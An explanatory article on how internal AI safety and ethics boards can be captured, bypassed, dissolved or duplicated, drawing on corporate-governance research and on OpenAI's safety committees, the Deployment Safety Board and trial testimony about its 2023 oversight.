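# How internal safety and ethics boards at AI companies are captured, bypassed, dissolved or duplicated

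## What are internal safety and ethics boards, and what can they decide?

Internal safety and ethics boards are groups that companies set up to examine the risks of the artificial intelligence (AI) they develop. Some consist of company directors, some of employees, and some of invited outsiders. Their work includes judging whether a new model is safe to release and advising on the sale of products to the police. Companies have no standard terms for these groups and variously call them boards, committees, councils, groups or teams. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, defines such a board broadly as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". The similar term "safety body" means any committee, council or team that a developer sets up to review the safety or ethics of its own work.

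Few internal safety and ethics boards are boards in the sense of company law. A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and is responsible for the company as a whole. A safety or ethics board usually has only the authority that the directors or the chief executive choose to give it. Much of the dispute about these boards concerns this dependence, because the people who create them are often the people whose decisions they are meant to check.

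### Four kinds of safety body

A board committee is a group of directors who exercise powers that the full board has delegated to them. One example is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Its members formally rank above the chief executive and can require reports from management. But directors tend to work part-time, and Schuett and colleagues point out that they rely on what management tells them.

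A management review group, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), consists of employees or executives who examine models or products and report to management. Members of such a group are close to the work and can question the engineers directly, but they are judging the plans of their own employer and often of their own superiors.

An advisory council, usually made up of outsiders, gives advice that the company does not have to follow. Google announced an eight-member council in March 2019 and closed it little more than a week later. Council members have careers elsewhere and lose little by resigning, but they see mainly what the company chooses to show them. *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, by O'Brien and Lerman, quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, as saying that the chief executive chooses which suggestions to adopt.

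The fourth kind is the safety team, a standing unit of employees who test models and design safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness team was an example until August 2026, when the company dissolved it and reassigned its duties, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

These bodies often form a chain. Under the first version of its rules for severe risks, OpenAI had the Preparedness team run evaluations and report regularly to the SAG. The SAG makes recommendations to the chief executive, and the SSC oversees the chief executive's decisions. If the team at the bottom stops producing evidence, the committee at the top can lose effective control even while it keeps all its formal powers.

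### From advice to veto

Safety bodies differ most in what happens when they object. Their powers form a ladder with four rungs:

- Advise: the body gives an opinion, and the decision-maker may ignore it.
- Review: company rules entitle the body to examine every case of a certain type, such as every major model release, before anyone decides. Management may overrule its finding, but skipping the examination breaks the rules.
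- Delay: the body can hold up a release until the company meets some condition, for example a further round of tests.
- Veto: the body can refuse outright, and the refusal stands unless someone with higher authority overturns it.

A board's powers can grow over time. When OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC in May 2024, the committee's task was to make recommendations to the full board. By September, OpenAI had given the committee authority, together with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. According to a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

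Other bodies are harder to classify. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, the SAG assesses every deployment within the framework's scope. It can recommend going ahead, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. These are powers of review, but the framework leaves all final decisions to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. It also lets leadership decide without the SAG's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". Releasing a model without SAG review would therefore depart from the normal procedure without clearly breaking the rules. The rules may change soon, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

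A body's formal powers are also an imperfect guide to its influence. Members of an advisory council can publish their objections or resign in protest, and a company that fears bad publicity or losing scarce engineers may give way. But a committee with a veto may never use it, either because management brings it only sound proposals or because its members want to avoid conflict.

### Where the power comes from

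A safety body's powers may come from the company's charter, its bylaws, a resolution of the board of directors, the chief executive, a contract with another organisation, or an agreement with a regulator. The source matters because whoever grants a power can usually withdraw it.

Powers delegated by the chief executive are the easiest to take away. OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and makes the final decision on amendments to the framework that describes the group's role. The board of directors may reverse a decision, but the SAG cannot make the board do so. Powers that come from the directors are safer from management, but the directors can repeal them by passing another resolution. A charter is harder to change because an amendment normally needs the shareholders' approval as well. Schuett and colleagues write that senior management or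 the directors can disband an internal body at their discretion.

If a board is set up by contract, another party can complain when the company ignores it. That party may be another developer or an investor, as with the Deployment Safety Board, the joint group through which OpenAI and Microsoft reviewed models before release in the GPT-4 period. It may also be a separate legal entity that exists only to do the reviewing. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed content on Facebook and Instagram, works through its own trust and company. In April 2023, Schuett and colleagues could find no other ethics board with the power to make binding decisions. Even then, a company may decide that a release is worth facing a claim for breach of contract.

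Regulators seldom have a direct say in a company's committees. OpenAI is an exception because a nonprofit controls it, and state attorneys general supervise nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". When OpenAI restructured its for-profit arm in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California each obtained commitments about the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in return for not objecting.

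The SSC's authority has three sources. The first is a written resolution of September 2024, in which the nonprofit's directors granted the committee its authority. The second is a contract between the nonprofit and the for-profit company, required by the memorandum with the California Attorney General, under which the committee has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The third is the memorandum itself, which neither side can terminate without the other's written consent.

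This makes it hard to withdraw the committee's powers quietly, but it has weak points. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require the attorney general's approval. The contract is between two organisations, one of which controls the other, and under the memorandum some people are expected to sit on both boards. That makes either party less likely to sue than an unrelated one would be. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) found that important questions about the safeguards were still unanswered, and OpenAI did not reply when the outlet asked how it would preserve the nonprofit's independence.

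### Factions and what they want

Factions may want to withdraw a board's powers or take them over. A faction is a group inside or around a company that shares an aim and competes with others for control. It may favour more caution or less.

Safety staff want time and computing power for tests, and their influence comes from knowing the results. Product leaders have launch dates to meet and usually have larger budgets. Investors and commercial partners can attach conditions to money the company needs, and Schuett and colleagues warn that new investors who care more about profit could gradually make a company prioritise safety less. A parent company can replace a subsidiary's directors or absorb its staff. Organised employees have no formal power, but they can sign petitions, talk to the press and leave.

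The groups overlap. A safety researcher may own shares whose value depends on the next launch, and a product manager may sign an open letter. The term "faction" fits only where people act together, over some time, to gain control of a decision, so not every disagreement between departments is a contest between factions.

### Capture, bypass, dissolution and duplication

Companies often reorganise, mostly for ordinary reasons, so a change to a safety body proves little by itself. The changes that matter are capture, bypass, dissolution and duplication, and each needs a test that distinguishes it from routine management.

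A safety body is captured when a faction it was meant to check or stay independent of gains control of its membership, agenda or information. New members alone don't establish capture, so the test is to compare who picks the members, who decides which cases they discuss, and who controls the evidence they receive before and after the change. If that control has shifted towards the people under review, the change goes beyond ordinary turnover.

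Bypass is a narrower term. It means making a decision without the required review by a safety body that still exists. Showing that this happened requires a rule that put the decision within the body's remit and evidence that the body did not review it. A company that openly narrows the remit beforehand has weakened the body but has not bypassed it. The term is hard to apply when the rules include an escape clause, like the one that lets OpenAI's leadership decide without the SAG.

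A body is dissolved when it ends, or when the company disperses its members and tasks so that it no longer acts as one unit. Companies often announce that the work will continue elsewhere, and this may be true, but the body has still been dissolved if no single group can produce a joint finding on the same subject. A team that moves to another department with its head, staff and mandate intact has not been dissolved.

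Duplication occurs when a company gives a second body the same task as an existing or former one, with different members or powers. It can be harmless or even useful. Schuett and colleagues accept that most ethics boards repeat work that others already do, but consider the extra protection worthwhile when the stakes are high. Sometimes the reason is legal. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the directors of the company's Irish subsidiary exercise their own oversight for the purposes of European Union rules. Duplication is suspicious if management can pick whichever answer it prefers when the two bodies disagree, because the second body then weakens the first.

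The example of Tarnfield, an invented company, shows how much depends on facts that an announcement leaves out. Tarnfield has a Release Group of six employees who review every new model and report to the chief executive. In a memo, the chief executive moves three of them to other jobs and replaces them with managers from the product division. He or she also transfers the group's testing staff to the engineering department and creates a Launch Council to assess models "from the customer's point of view".

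Product leaders have captured the Release Group if its three new members still report to the head of product, who now decides which test results the group sees. They have bypassed it if the Launch Council approves the next model without telling the group. If the remaining members stop meeting and drift into separate product teams, the group has dissolved, even if nobody says so. If both bodies keep assessing the same models, they are duplicating each other's work. Tarnfield has simply reorganised if the new members bring experience the group lacked, the test results keep arriving, and the company respects the group's next objection.

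Suppose instead that the newcomers come from the safety department and want Tarnfield to stop training larger models altogether. If the company created the Release Group to be independent of both departments, product leaders could complain of capture under the same definition.

Real cases can be just as ambiguous. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, described how Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismantled a safety team and weeks later announced that he would lead a new body "with the same charge". This could be called dissolving the team, or duplicating it with different members. A critic might also call it capture, because Altman sat on the committee that would examine his own company's safety decisions. A defender could answer that he was one of four directors on the committee and that the full board had the final say.

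Bypassing, dissolving or duplicating a board tends to leave traces that a patient outsider might find, such as a launch date, an organisation chart or a second charter. Calling a board captured also requires a judgement about what it was for and whose interests its members serve, and colleagues in the same company may disagree about both. People also use the word as an accusation, against safety-minded groups as well as commercial interests. After OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, for example, some commentators blamed the influence of effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk.

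Google's short-lived 2019 council can be read both ways. More than 2,400 employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, from the council over past comments they considered hostile to transgender people and immigrants. They saw themselves as keeping an unsuitable person off an ethics panel. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had agreed to serve, told O'Brien and Lerman that political diversity on the council made sense. Someone who shared her view might have seen the petitioners as an organised group of staff trying to decide which outsiders could advise the company. Google closed the council before either side could gain control of it.

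## How does one group gain control of a safety body?

The Google employees who petitioned against Kay Coles James tried to change the 2019 council by removing a member. A faction can also choose a safety body's chair, set its agenda, filter the information its members receive, control their budget and pay, or change whom they report to. Most of these moves don't change the body's name, size or written mandate, so an outsider comparing its old and new charters may find no difference.

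### Appointing and removing members

Whoever appoints the members can change a safety body slowly by filling each vacancy with someone who shares their views. Removing members is faster but attracts attention, and short terms often make it unnecessary. For example, OpenAI's leadership could drop a persistent objector from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) by leaving them off the next yearly list of members. Members who know this may object less often, even if nobody is ever dropped. The group would look the same to outsiders because it would have as many seats as before, and the new members may be just as well qualified.

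Economists have measured this kind of change on ordinary company boards. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, proposed a simple formula:

Co-option = number of directors who joined after the chief executive took office ÷ total number of directors

Chief executives usually have some say in choosing new directors, who may feel loyal to them in return. Directors who were there first have less reason for loyalty, and some of them hired the chief executive. Coles and colleagues therefore used a second measure, "non-co-opted independence", which is the share of all directors who are independent (they neither work for the company nor have close ties to it) and were already serving when the chief executive arrived.

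Suppose a new chief executive inherits a board of ten, eight of them independent. Over six years, five of the eight retire and five legally independent newcomers replace them. The annual report still shows a board that is 80 per cent independent, but co-option has risen from 0 to 0.5 and non-co-opted independence has fallen from 0.8 to 0.3.

Coles and colleagues found much the same in real companies, using data on large and medium-sized listed US firms from 1996 to 2010. The share of independent directors stayed at around 69 per cent however long the chief executive had served. Co-option, the share of directors who had joined under the current chief executive, rose steadily with tenure and averaged 47 per cent.

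Boards with more directors who had joined under the chief executive were less likely to dismiss them when the company's shares did badly. The usual link between poor share performance and dismissal weakened by almost two-thirds when the proportion of such directors rose from its average by one standard deviation, or about three seats on a board of ten. It nearly vanished when every director had joined under the chief executive. The same three-seat increase went with about 7 per cent more pay for the chief executive and 3 per cent more capital spending. Whether directors were legally independent explained much less, and independent directors who had joined under the chief executive seemed to be weak monitors too.

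The dismissal result is somewhat uncertain, because companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive. Coles and colleagues counted every departure before age 60 as forced, which must include some people who left by choice.

It is also hard to tell what caused what, because a successful chief executive might both earn more and stay long enough to see most of the board replaced. Coles and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing each company with itself over time and adjusting for the chief executive's years in office. They also used a 2002 rule change, when the two main US stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short mostly complied by adding new independent directors, who arrived under a sitting chief executive. The reform was meant to make boards more independent, but it also raised co-option, for reasons that had little to do with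 each company's performance.

In this test, the link with pay held up well. The link with dismissals was weaker statistically but remained, and the link with capital spending was no longer distinguishable from chance. The method also depends on other reforms that came into force at about the same time, including a requirement for fully independent audit and pay committees, having had equal effects on both groups of companies. Companies that had lacked an independent majority may well have had more to change.

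Later research supports the general idea but is divided on whether co-option is bad. *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* finds that co-opted boards were less likely to adopt clawbacks (rules that let a company recover pay from its executives), especially if at least one co-opted director sat on the pay committee. This finding is the closest to the situation of a safety committee, because it suggests that who sits on a small committee can matter as well as who sits on the whole board. *The bright side of co‐opted boards*, by contrast, links co-option to more innovation, on the grounds that managers who fear less for their jobs can take more risks.

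Both findings fit the view that a co-opted board gives the chief executive more freedom. Shareholders may gain from that freedom if it produces useful inventions. It is a problem for a safety body whenever the chief executive wants to release a model and the members should be ready to object. A cautious chief executive could also use it to hold back a release that investors want.

### Bringing critics inside

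A company can fill a board with allies, but it can also appoint its critics. The sociologist Philip Selznick called this co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government agency set up in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor farming region. He defined co-optation as an organisation taking new people into its leadership or policy-making to ward off a threat to its stability or existence.

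Selznick's "co-optation" is easily confused with the "co-option" that Coles and colleagues measure. Co-optation is a bargain in which an organisation gives a possible opponent a place inside it in return for less opposition. Co-option is the share of directors appointed after the chief executive took office. Anyone can calculate it from appointment dates, and it includes these directors whether they are the chief executive's friends or strangers.

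According to Selznick, the TVA made such a bargain with the valley's established farming institutions. It ran its agricultural programme through them, which helped it win local support, but they then shaped the programme to suit their own interests. He distinguished this informal co-optation, in which an organisation gives way to people who already have power, from formal co-optation, in which it gives people a public role but keeps the decisions for itself. According to *Missing in Action* (2015), a central concern of Selznick's work is how interest groups deflect an organisation from its goals. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) credits the TVA book with inspiring later scholars to study organisations as places of political struggle.

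An advisory council of outsiders can become a form of formal co-optation. A company that invites a prominent critic to join may share confidential plans with them and ask them to raise objections privately first. The critic gains access and perhaps some influence, while the company faces one less opponent in public. The council also looks stronger from outside because it now includes someone known for independence. But the newcomers may instead change the company's policy if it depends on their goodwill, for example because its own researchers would leave with them.

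Selznick's book studies a single agency, and historians can read the same events differently. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the TVA's early years, gives more weight to open conflict and "ruthless domination". Co-optation is therefore best treated as a possible explanation to check in each case. A critic who falls silent after joining a council may have been co-opted, or may have learned something that answered the criticism.

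### Choosing the chair and setting the agenda

The chair of a committee usually calls its meetings, decides how long to discuss each case and drafts the conclusion. Suppose three of six reviewers think a model needs another month of tests. One chair might tell management that the group is evenly split over a delay, while another might write that members "raised some questions about timing". Neither has changed a vote, and an outsider who sees only the list of members can't tell which kind of chair the committee has.

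Some indirect evidence suggests that chairing a board matters. In the companies that Coles and colleagues examined, chief executives who also chaired the board were less likely to lose their jobs. This may be because they controlled the board's discussions, but boards may also give the chair to people they already trust. Coles and colleagues included the variable only to adjust their other results and did not test what caused the link.

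The agenda determines which decisions a safety body reviews. Managers who control it can describe a new model as a minor update, or divide a large change into several small ones that each fall below the threshold for review. They can also submit an item so late that a delay would break a contract. The reviewers may then examine every case on their list with complete independence and still miss the most important one, and their minutes would still show regular meetings and a full workload.

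When a safety body reviews only major models, managers who have the right to decide which models count as major can leave it with nothing to review, without breaking any rule. If the people under review gain that right and use it to keep difficult cases from the body, they have captured it, even though this resembles a bypass.

### Controlling the information

A group can influence a safety body's decisions by controlling the information its members receive. A product department that takes over the testing staff could choose which experiments to run, how many attempts to allow and which results to include in the summary. It could mislead the members without falsifying anything, for example by correctly reporting that a model failed to complete a dangerous task in ten attempts but leaving out that the engineers had not yet given it the tools it would have after release.

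This can happen without anyone intending it. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) quotes Ben Bernanke, then head of the US central bank, on the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. He said that senior managers at some firms knew about the risky mortgages on their own books but did not realise that they were also exposed through other investment vehicles and complex securities. Different parts of each firm held the information, but no one had put it together for the people in charge.

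Bonuses can make the problem worse. Ellul and Yerramilli cite Kashyap, Rajan and Stein, who argued that high performance pay gives traders a reason to exploit weaknesses in a bank's internal measurements. Risk managers may know about this incentive and still be unable to control it. An AI developer that rewards its teams for meeting launch dates could similarly encourage them to choose tests that a model is likely to pass.

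Controlling what engineers tell the committee is probably the hardest method of control for outsiders to detect, because the committee's decisions may be sensible given the evidence it received. Outsiders would have to compare what the engineers knew with what they passed on. Even committee members may be unable to do that unless they can speak directly to the testing staff and order their own experiments.

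### Budget, pay and the reporting line

A safety body's budget determines how many people it employs and how much computing power it has for tests. Without changing the body's mandate, management can cut that budget or keep it the same while the number of models to review doubles. Members' pay matters too, because if their bonuses depend on sales, each objection may reduce their own income.

A safety body's reporting line determines who receives its findings and, usually, who evaluates its members' work. Suppose a safety team reports to the board of directors, and a reorganisation places it under the head of product. The team may keep its staff, office and job titles, but the head of product now reads each warning first, can ask for changes, and can influence its members' promotions.

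The study by Ellul and Yerramilli is the best available test of whether rank and pay matter in practice, though it concerns banks. They examined 72 listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78 per cent of the assets of the country's banking system at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they gave every bank a score based on six facts:

- whether it had a chief risk officer, the official responsible for risks across the whole bank
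- whether this person was an executive officer
- whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives
- how his or her pay, without shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay
- whether at least one independent member of the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average

The researchers combined the six facts into a single index. They did not have to choose how much weight to give each fact, because they used a statistical method that sets the weights based on how the facts vary together.

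The records show that the title of chief risk officer can mean little. Forty per cent of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, and all had one by 2008. Yet over that period the risk officer held executive rank in only about 40 per cent of cases and was among the five best-paid people in about 20 per cent. Because every bank had a risk officer by 2008, the existence of the post could not show which banks were better protected on the eve of the crisis.

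Shares in banks with higher scores on the index lost less on bad days. Ellul and Yerramilli measured "tail risk", the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. It was 4.7 per cent for the typical bank. A score one standard deviation higher went with a tail risk of about 4.4 per cent when they compared different banks, and about 4.1 per cent when they compared the same bank in different years. Banks that had scored well in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and better profits during the crisis.

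However, cautious banks may both take fewer risks and respect their risk officers, in which case promoting the risk officer of a reckless bank would achieve little. Some of the evidence supports this. Banks with large losses in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had lower scores in the following years than other banks, and their scores did not improve faster. The losses do not seem to have changed these banks' attitude to risk.

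To separate the two explanations, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from the improvements that other banks of similar size had made between 1998 and 2000, which the bank's own attitude to risk should not have affected. The score was still linked to lower risk, both in this test and in another that accounted for a bank's past risk, so a bank's changing appetite for risk is unlikely to explain the whole result. But banks of similar size may have faced the same pressures from markets and regulators, which could have affected their risk directly. Ellul and Yerramilli consider both explanations important and hard to tell apart.

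The study also doesn't show which part of a risk function matters most. As separate factors, neither the risk officer's relative pay nor the quality of the board committee had a clear link with tail risk within the same bank over time; only the full index did. The results are some reason to believe that a strong risk function helps, but they don't show whether an AI company should give its head of safety a higher rank or its safety committee more meetings.

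### Formal structure and daily work

Ellul and Yerramilli set out to test their theory against the alternative that banks appoint risk managers without real power only to satisfy their supervisors. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan had explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) why organisations in general might do this. They called the gap between an organisation's formal structure and its actual work "decoupling".

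Meyer and Rowan accepted the usual explanation that departments and committees help to coordinate complicated work, but they added a second. They argued that laws, professions and public opinion create shared beliefs about what a responsible organisation looks like. An organisation that adopts the expected offices and procedures gains legitimacy and resources, and is more likely to survive, whether or not these improve its work. Meyer and Rowan called such beliefs "myths" because people take them for granted without checking their results. In one of their examples, organisations added safety programmes once safety had become a public issue with its own professionals.

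Enforcing every procedure these expectations call for might slow an organisation down, but openly dropping the procedures would lose it public support. It can avoid the choice by keeping the procedures on paper while daily work departs from them. This lasts only if people inside don't inspect the gap too closely. Meyer and Rowan write that "a logic of confidence and good faith" takes the place of inspection and evaluation.

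Unlike capture, decoupling requires no faction or takeover. A safety board can be powerless from its first day, even if its founders wanted it to work, because nobody connected it to the launch process. Replacing the members might restore a captured board, but it would not help a decoupled one, because no engineer or manager is waiting for its findings. A faction may also prefer to leave a board decoupled, since capturing it would bring little influence.

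*Institutionalized Organizations* offers a theory with testable propositions but does not measure how often decoupling occurs. For technology companies, the best evidence comes from interviews with people who do ethics work. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) talked to staff in Silicon Valley whom they call "ethics owners". In company language, "owning" a task means being responsible for it, often across several departments. Metcalf and colleagues found that the commitment to ethics was in tension with three older industry beliefs and at risk of being absorbed into them. These beliefs were meritocracy (the most able people rise and deserve trust), technological solutionism (most problems have a technical fix) and market fundamentalism (the market is the best judge of what to build).

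Because colleagues share these beliefs, they could weaken a review without opposing it or planning to weaken it. If a reviewer objects to a product, an engineer who believes in technical fixes may offer to build a better filter. The reviewer then appears to have had an effect, but the discussion has shifted from whether to sell the product to how to improve it.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), another qualitative study of AI ethics workers, describes decoupling. Companies adopted AI ethics policies, but these were only loosely connected to what staff did and to the results. Leaders gave too little support, and companies judged success by product performance. Ethics workers, whom the study calls "ethics entrepreneurs", had little formal authority and had to rely on personal influence to win support for their ideas throughout the company. This often carried high personal risk, which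 could be especially acute for people from marginalised backgrounds.

Control that depends on personal influence is easy to lose. An ethics worker who succeeds because one vice-president listens can lose all influence when that vice-president changes jobs, even though the rules and the worker's title stay the same. Factions inside the company and outsiders may not notice the change, but the worker's next objection will be politely acknowledged and not acted on.

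Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) paid more attention to remedies in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. They conducted semi-structured interviews with people in industry, preparing topics but leaving room for other answers. They asked which structures helped or hindered interviewees' work, what arrangements interviewees hoped for, and what would have to happen to get there. The study focused on large companies that develop or use AI. It treats organisational structure as a possible support for responsible work as well as an obstacle, which usefully corrects the idea that every formal process is for show.

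Interviews like these are good at showing how influence works from day to day, which no charter records. They are weaker evidence of how common a problem is. Frustrated people may be more willing to talk, and a product manager might describe the same disagreement as a reasonable decision that the ethics staff disliked. Interviews alone also cannot show that weak formal authority caused a bad release, because that would require comparing the company with similar ones where formal authority was strong.

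### From listed companies and banks to AI developers

The board and bank studies have the comparisons that interviews lack, but AI developers differ from the companies in them. Coles and colleagues had thousands of observations of listed firms, while only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models. Google's parent company resembles the firms in that sample, but OpenAI does not because a nonprofit controls it. Repeating the calculation on so few companies with such different structures is unlikely to give a reliable answer.

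Outcomes are also harder to measure for AI safety than for finance. Investors can judge a company by its share price every trading day, and banks have a long record of losses, but no comparable figure exists for the danger of an AI model. A developer may release several models after weak reviews without visible harm, either because the models were safe or because it was lucky. Even low tail risk for shareholders would not show that the models were safe, since much of the damage from a dangerous model could fall on people who own no shares in the company.

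Banks also work under supervisors who can examine their books and rules about how much capital they must hold, so a risk officer can tell a trader that the regulator will object. The head of safety at an AI company often has less outside support, so the same rank and salary might bring less influence. Or they might bring more, because AI developers compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom would leave if the company overruled its safety staff too often.

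The co-option formula can be misleading when a founder is still in charge. If the founder has been chief executive since the company began, almost every director will have joined later, so co-option will be close to 1 however independent they are. A director whom a regulator or a hostile investor forced onto the board also counts as co-opted, because the formula uses only the date of appointment, not who proposed the director or who can remove them. Outsiders can still calculate it for any board whose history is public, including the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023.

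The same figure would be of little use for a management review group. The chief executive or a deputy usually chooses its members from among the company's employees, so nearly all of them would count as co-opted from the start. A more informative figure would be the share of members who report, directly or through their managers, to someone responsible for launching the product. In the Tarnfield example, where product managers took three of the six seats, that share would rise from zero to one half if none of the original members reported to such a person. The figure would still not show who controls the testing staff.

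## What happened to safety oversight at OpenAI in 2023?

In 2023 two bodies could check what OpenAI's managers did with powerful models. The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which OpenAI shared with Microsoft, reviewed models before release. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the whole company and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. They dismissed him on 17 November after concluding that they could no longer rely on what he told them, which had included statements about the DSB. Within a week he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him had agreed to leave the board.

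Much of the detail became public through *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI, accused Altman and others of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was untrustworthy, so they asked his former colleagues about the DSB and the dismissal.

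The evidence varies in quality. Messages and memos from 2022 and 2023 are the best record of what people said at the time, though their writers may have been mistaken or had a case to make. Several witnesses gave depositions, which are sworn testimony recorded before a trial. Lying in a deposition is a crime, and the other side can ask questions too, but the witnesses were describing events from two or three years earlier. Claims made in podcasts and memoirs are not tested by cross-examination.

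Press accounts of testimony are least reliable where they paraphrase. Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives* reports that Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, accused Altman of creating chaos. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she recalled Musk "creating chaos" among the company's executives. Eastern Eye's version fits the rest of her testimony better.

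Some witnesses also had interests of their own. Murati and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist in 2023, now run AI companies that compete with it. Shivon Zilis, a director until March 2023, has children with Musk.

### The Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) included members from OpenAI and Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was building its models into products such as the Bing search engine. In 2023, OpenAI described the DSB as approving decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability level, which would give it a veto on paper. Little is public about how the members voted or who could overrule them.

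Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2021, said in her deposition that the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's (2026) live coverage of the trial. She compared making AI models to alchemy rather than chemistry, because nobody had a clear-cut test for safety. Even a review that followed every rule could therefore miss a serious problem.

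Three incidents raise the question of whether OpenAI and Microsoft respected the DSB.

The first incident occurred in India in late 2022, some months before OpenAI released GPT-4. Microsoft gave some Bing users there results from an early version of the model before the DSB had finished its review. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, told the court about the test. When a former OpenAI researcher described it to reporters in 2024, Microsoft at first denied using an OpenAI model in India, then acknowledged that it had used the early GPT-4 model without prior review. The evidence for this incident is strong because Microsoft's admission agrees with sworn testimony, and a company rarely admits to something so embarrassing unless it is true.

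It is also a clear case of bypass. The model was within the DSB's remit, but Microsoft tested it on members of the public without waiting for the board's decision. The test was small, and nobody has shown that it harmed anyone. But it reveals a weakness in relying on a partner company to complain when someone ignores the rules. Microsoft ignored them itself, and OpenAI had good reasons not to complain because it depended on Microsoft for money and computing power.

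Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined OpenAI's board in 2018, testified under oath about a second incident. She said Altman told the directors that three variants of a model had been through safety review when only one had. Her testimony is stronger evidence of what Altman told the board, since she was one of the directors he was informing, than of what the DSB had reviewed, since she did not sit on it. The DSB's records should settle the matter by showing which variants it had considered by the date of the meeting.

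Even if McCauley is right, OpenAI did not necessarily bypass the DSB, because it could still have sent the other two variants for review before releasing them. But the directors would have been misinformed. A director who believes that reviewers have cleared a product has no reason to ask when the review will take place, so one false assurance can disable the directors' oversight even while the reviewers continue their work.

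In the third incident, Murati testified, Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. She checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and concluded that this was wrong. When a lawyer asked whether Altman "was telling the truth when he made that statement", Murati answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). The model was GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4, according to a New Yorker investigation cited in *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

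The test in India used an early version of the original GPT-4, about a year before OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. Some secondary accounts wrongly merge this test with Altman's statement, which makes it appear that GPT-4 Turbo launched in India without approval. Others describe the statement as if OpenAI had then released GPT-4 Turbo without a review.

The reports that quote Murati most directly support a narrower claim. She said under oath that Altman misreported the lawyers' view and that she checked it. Her "no" does not establish that the DSB never reviewed the model, and Dupré's report leaves that question open, so it would be wrong to list GPT-4 Turbo as a proven bypass. If Murati's check led to a review, the system worked in this case, though only because one executive doubted another and asked.

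Altman's motive is also uncertain. He may have tried to skip the review to save time, or he may have misunderstood a conversation with the lawyers. Murati knew firsthand what Altman told her but could only infer why he said it.

In all three incidents, the DSB kept its members and mandate but lost, or nearly lost, control over which models it reviewed and what others heard about its work. An outsider reading a description of the DSB in 2023 would have learned that it was a joint board with the power to approve releases, but not that it had these problems.

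### Six directors and three empty seats

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 to keep AI research from serving only private interests. In June 2015, Altman proposed in an email to Musk that "safety should be a first-class requirement", according to The Verge's (2026) list of exhibits from the trial. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, the nonprofit's directors kept control of it, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to the investors. Their remit was far wider than a safety committee's, but they were the last people inside the company who could overrule Altman on safety.

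The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Zilis and Reid Hoffman, an investor with stakes in other AI companies, left in March. Will Hurd, a former congressman, left in the summer to run for president. Three of the six remaining members worked for OpenAI (Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president) and three did not (McCauley, Toner and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora).

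The six directors could not agree on who should fill the empty seats. The employees and the outsiders had equal votes, so either group, voting together, could block the other's candidates. The choice mattered because three new directors would have made up a third of a nine-member board and could have decided most disputes. The deadlock kept either group from filling the board with its allies, but it also left OpenAI with a small board while its products were reaching hundreds of millions of people.

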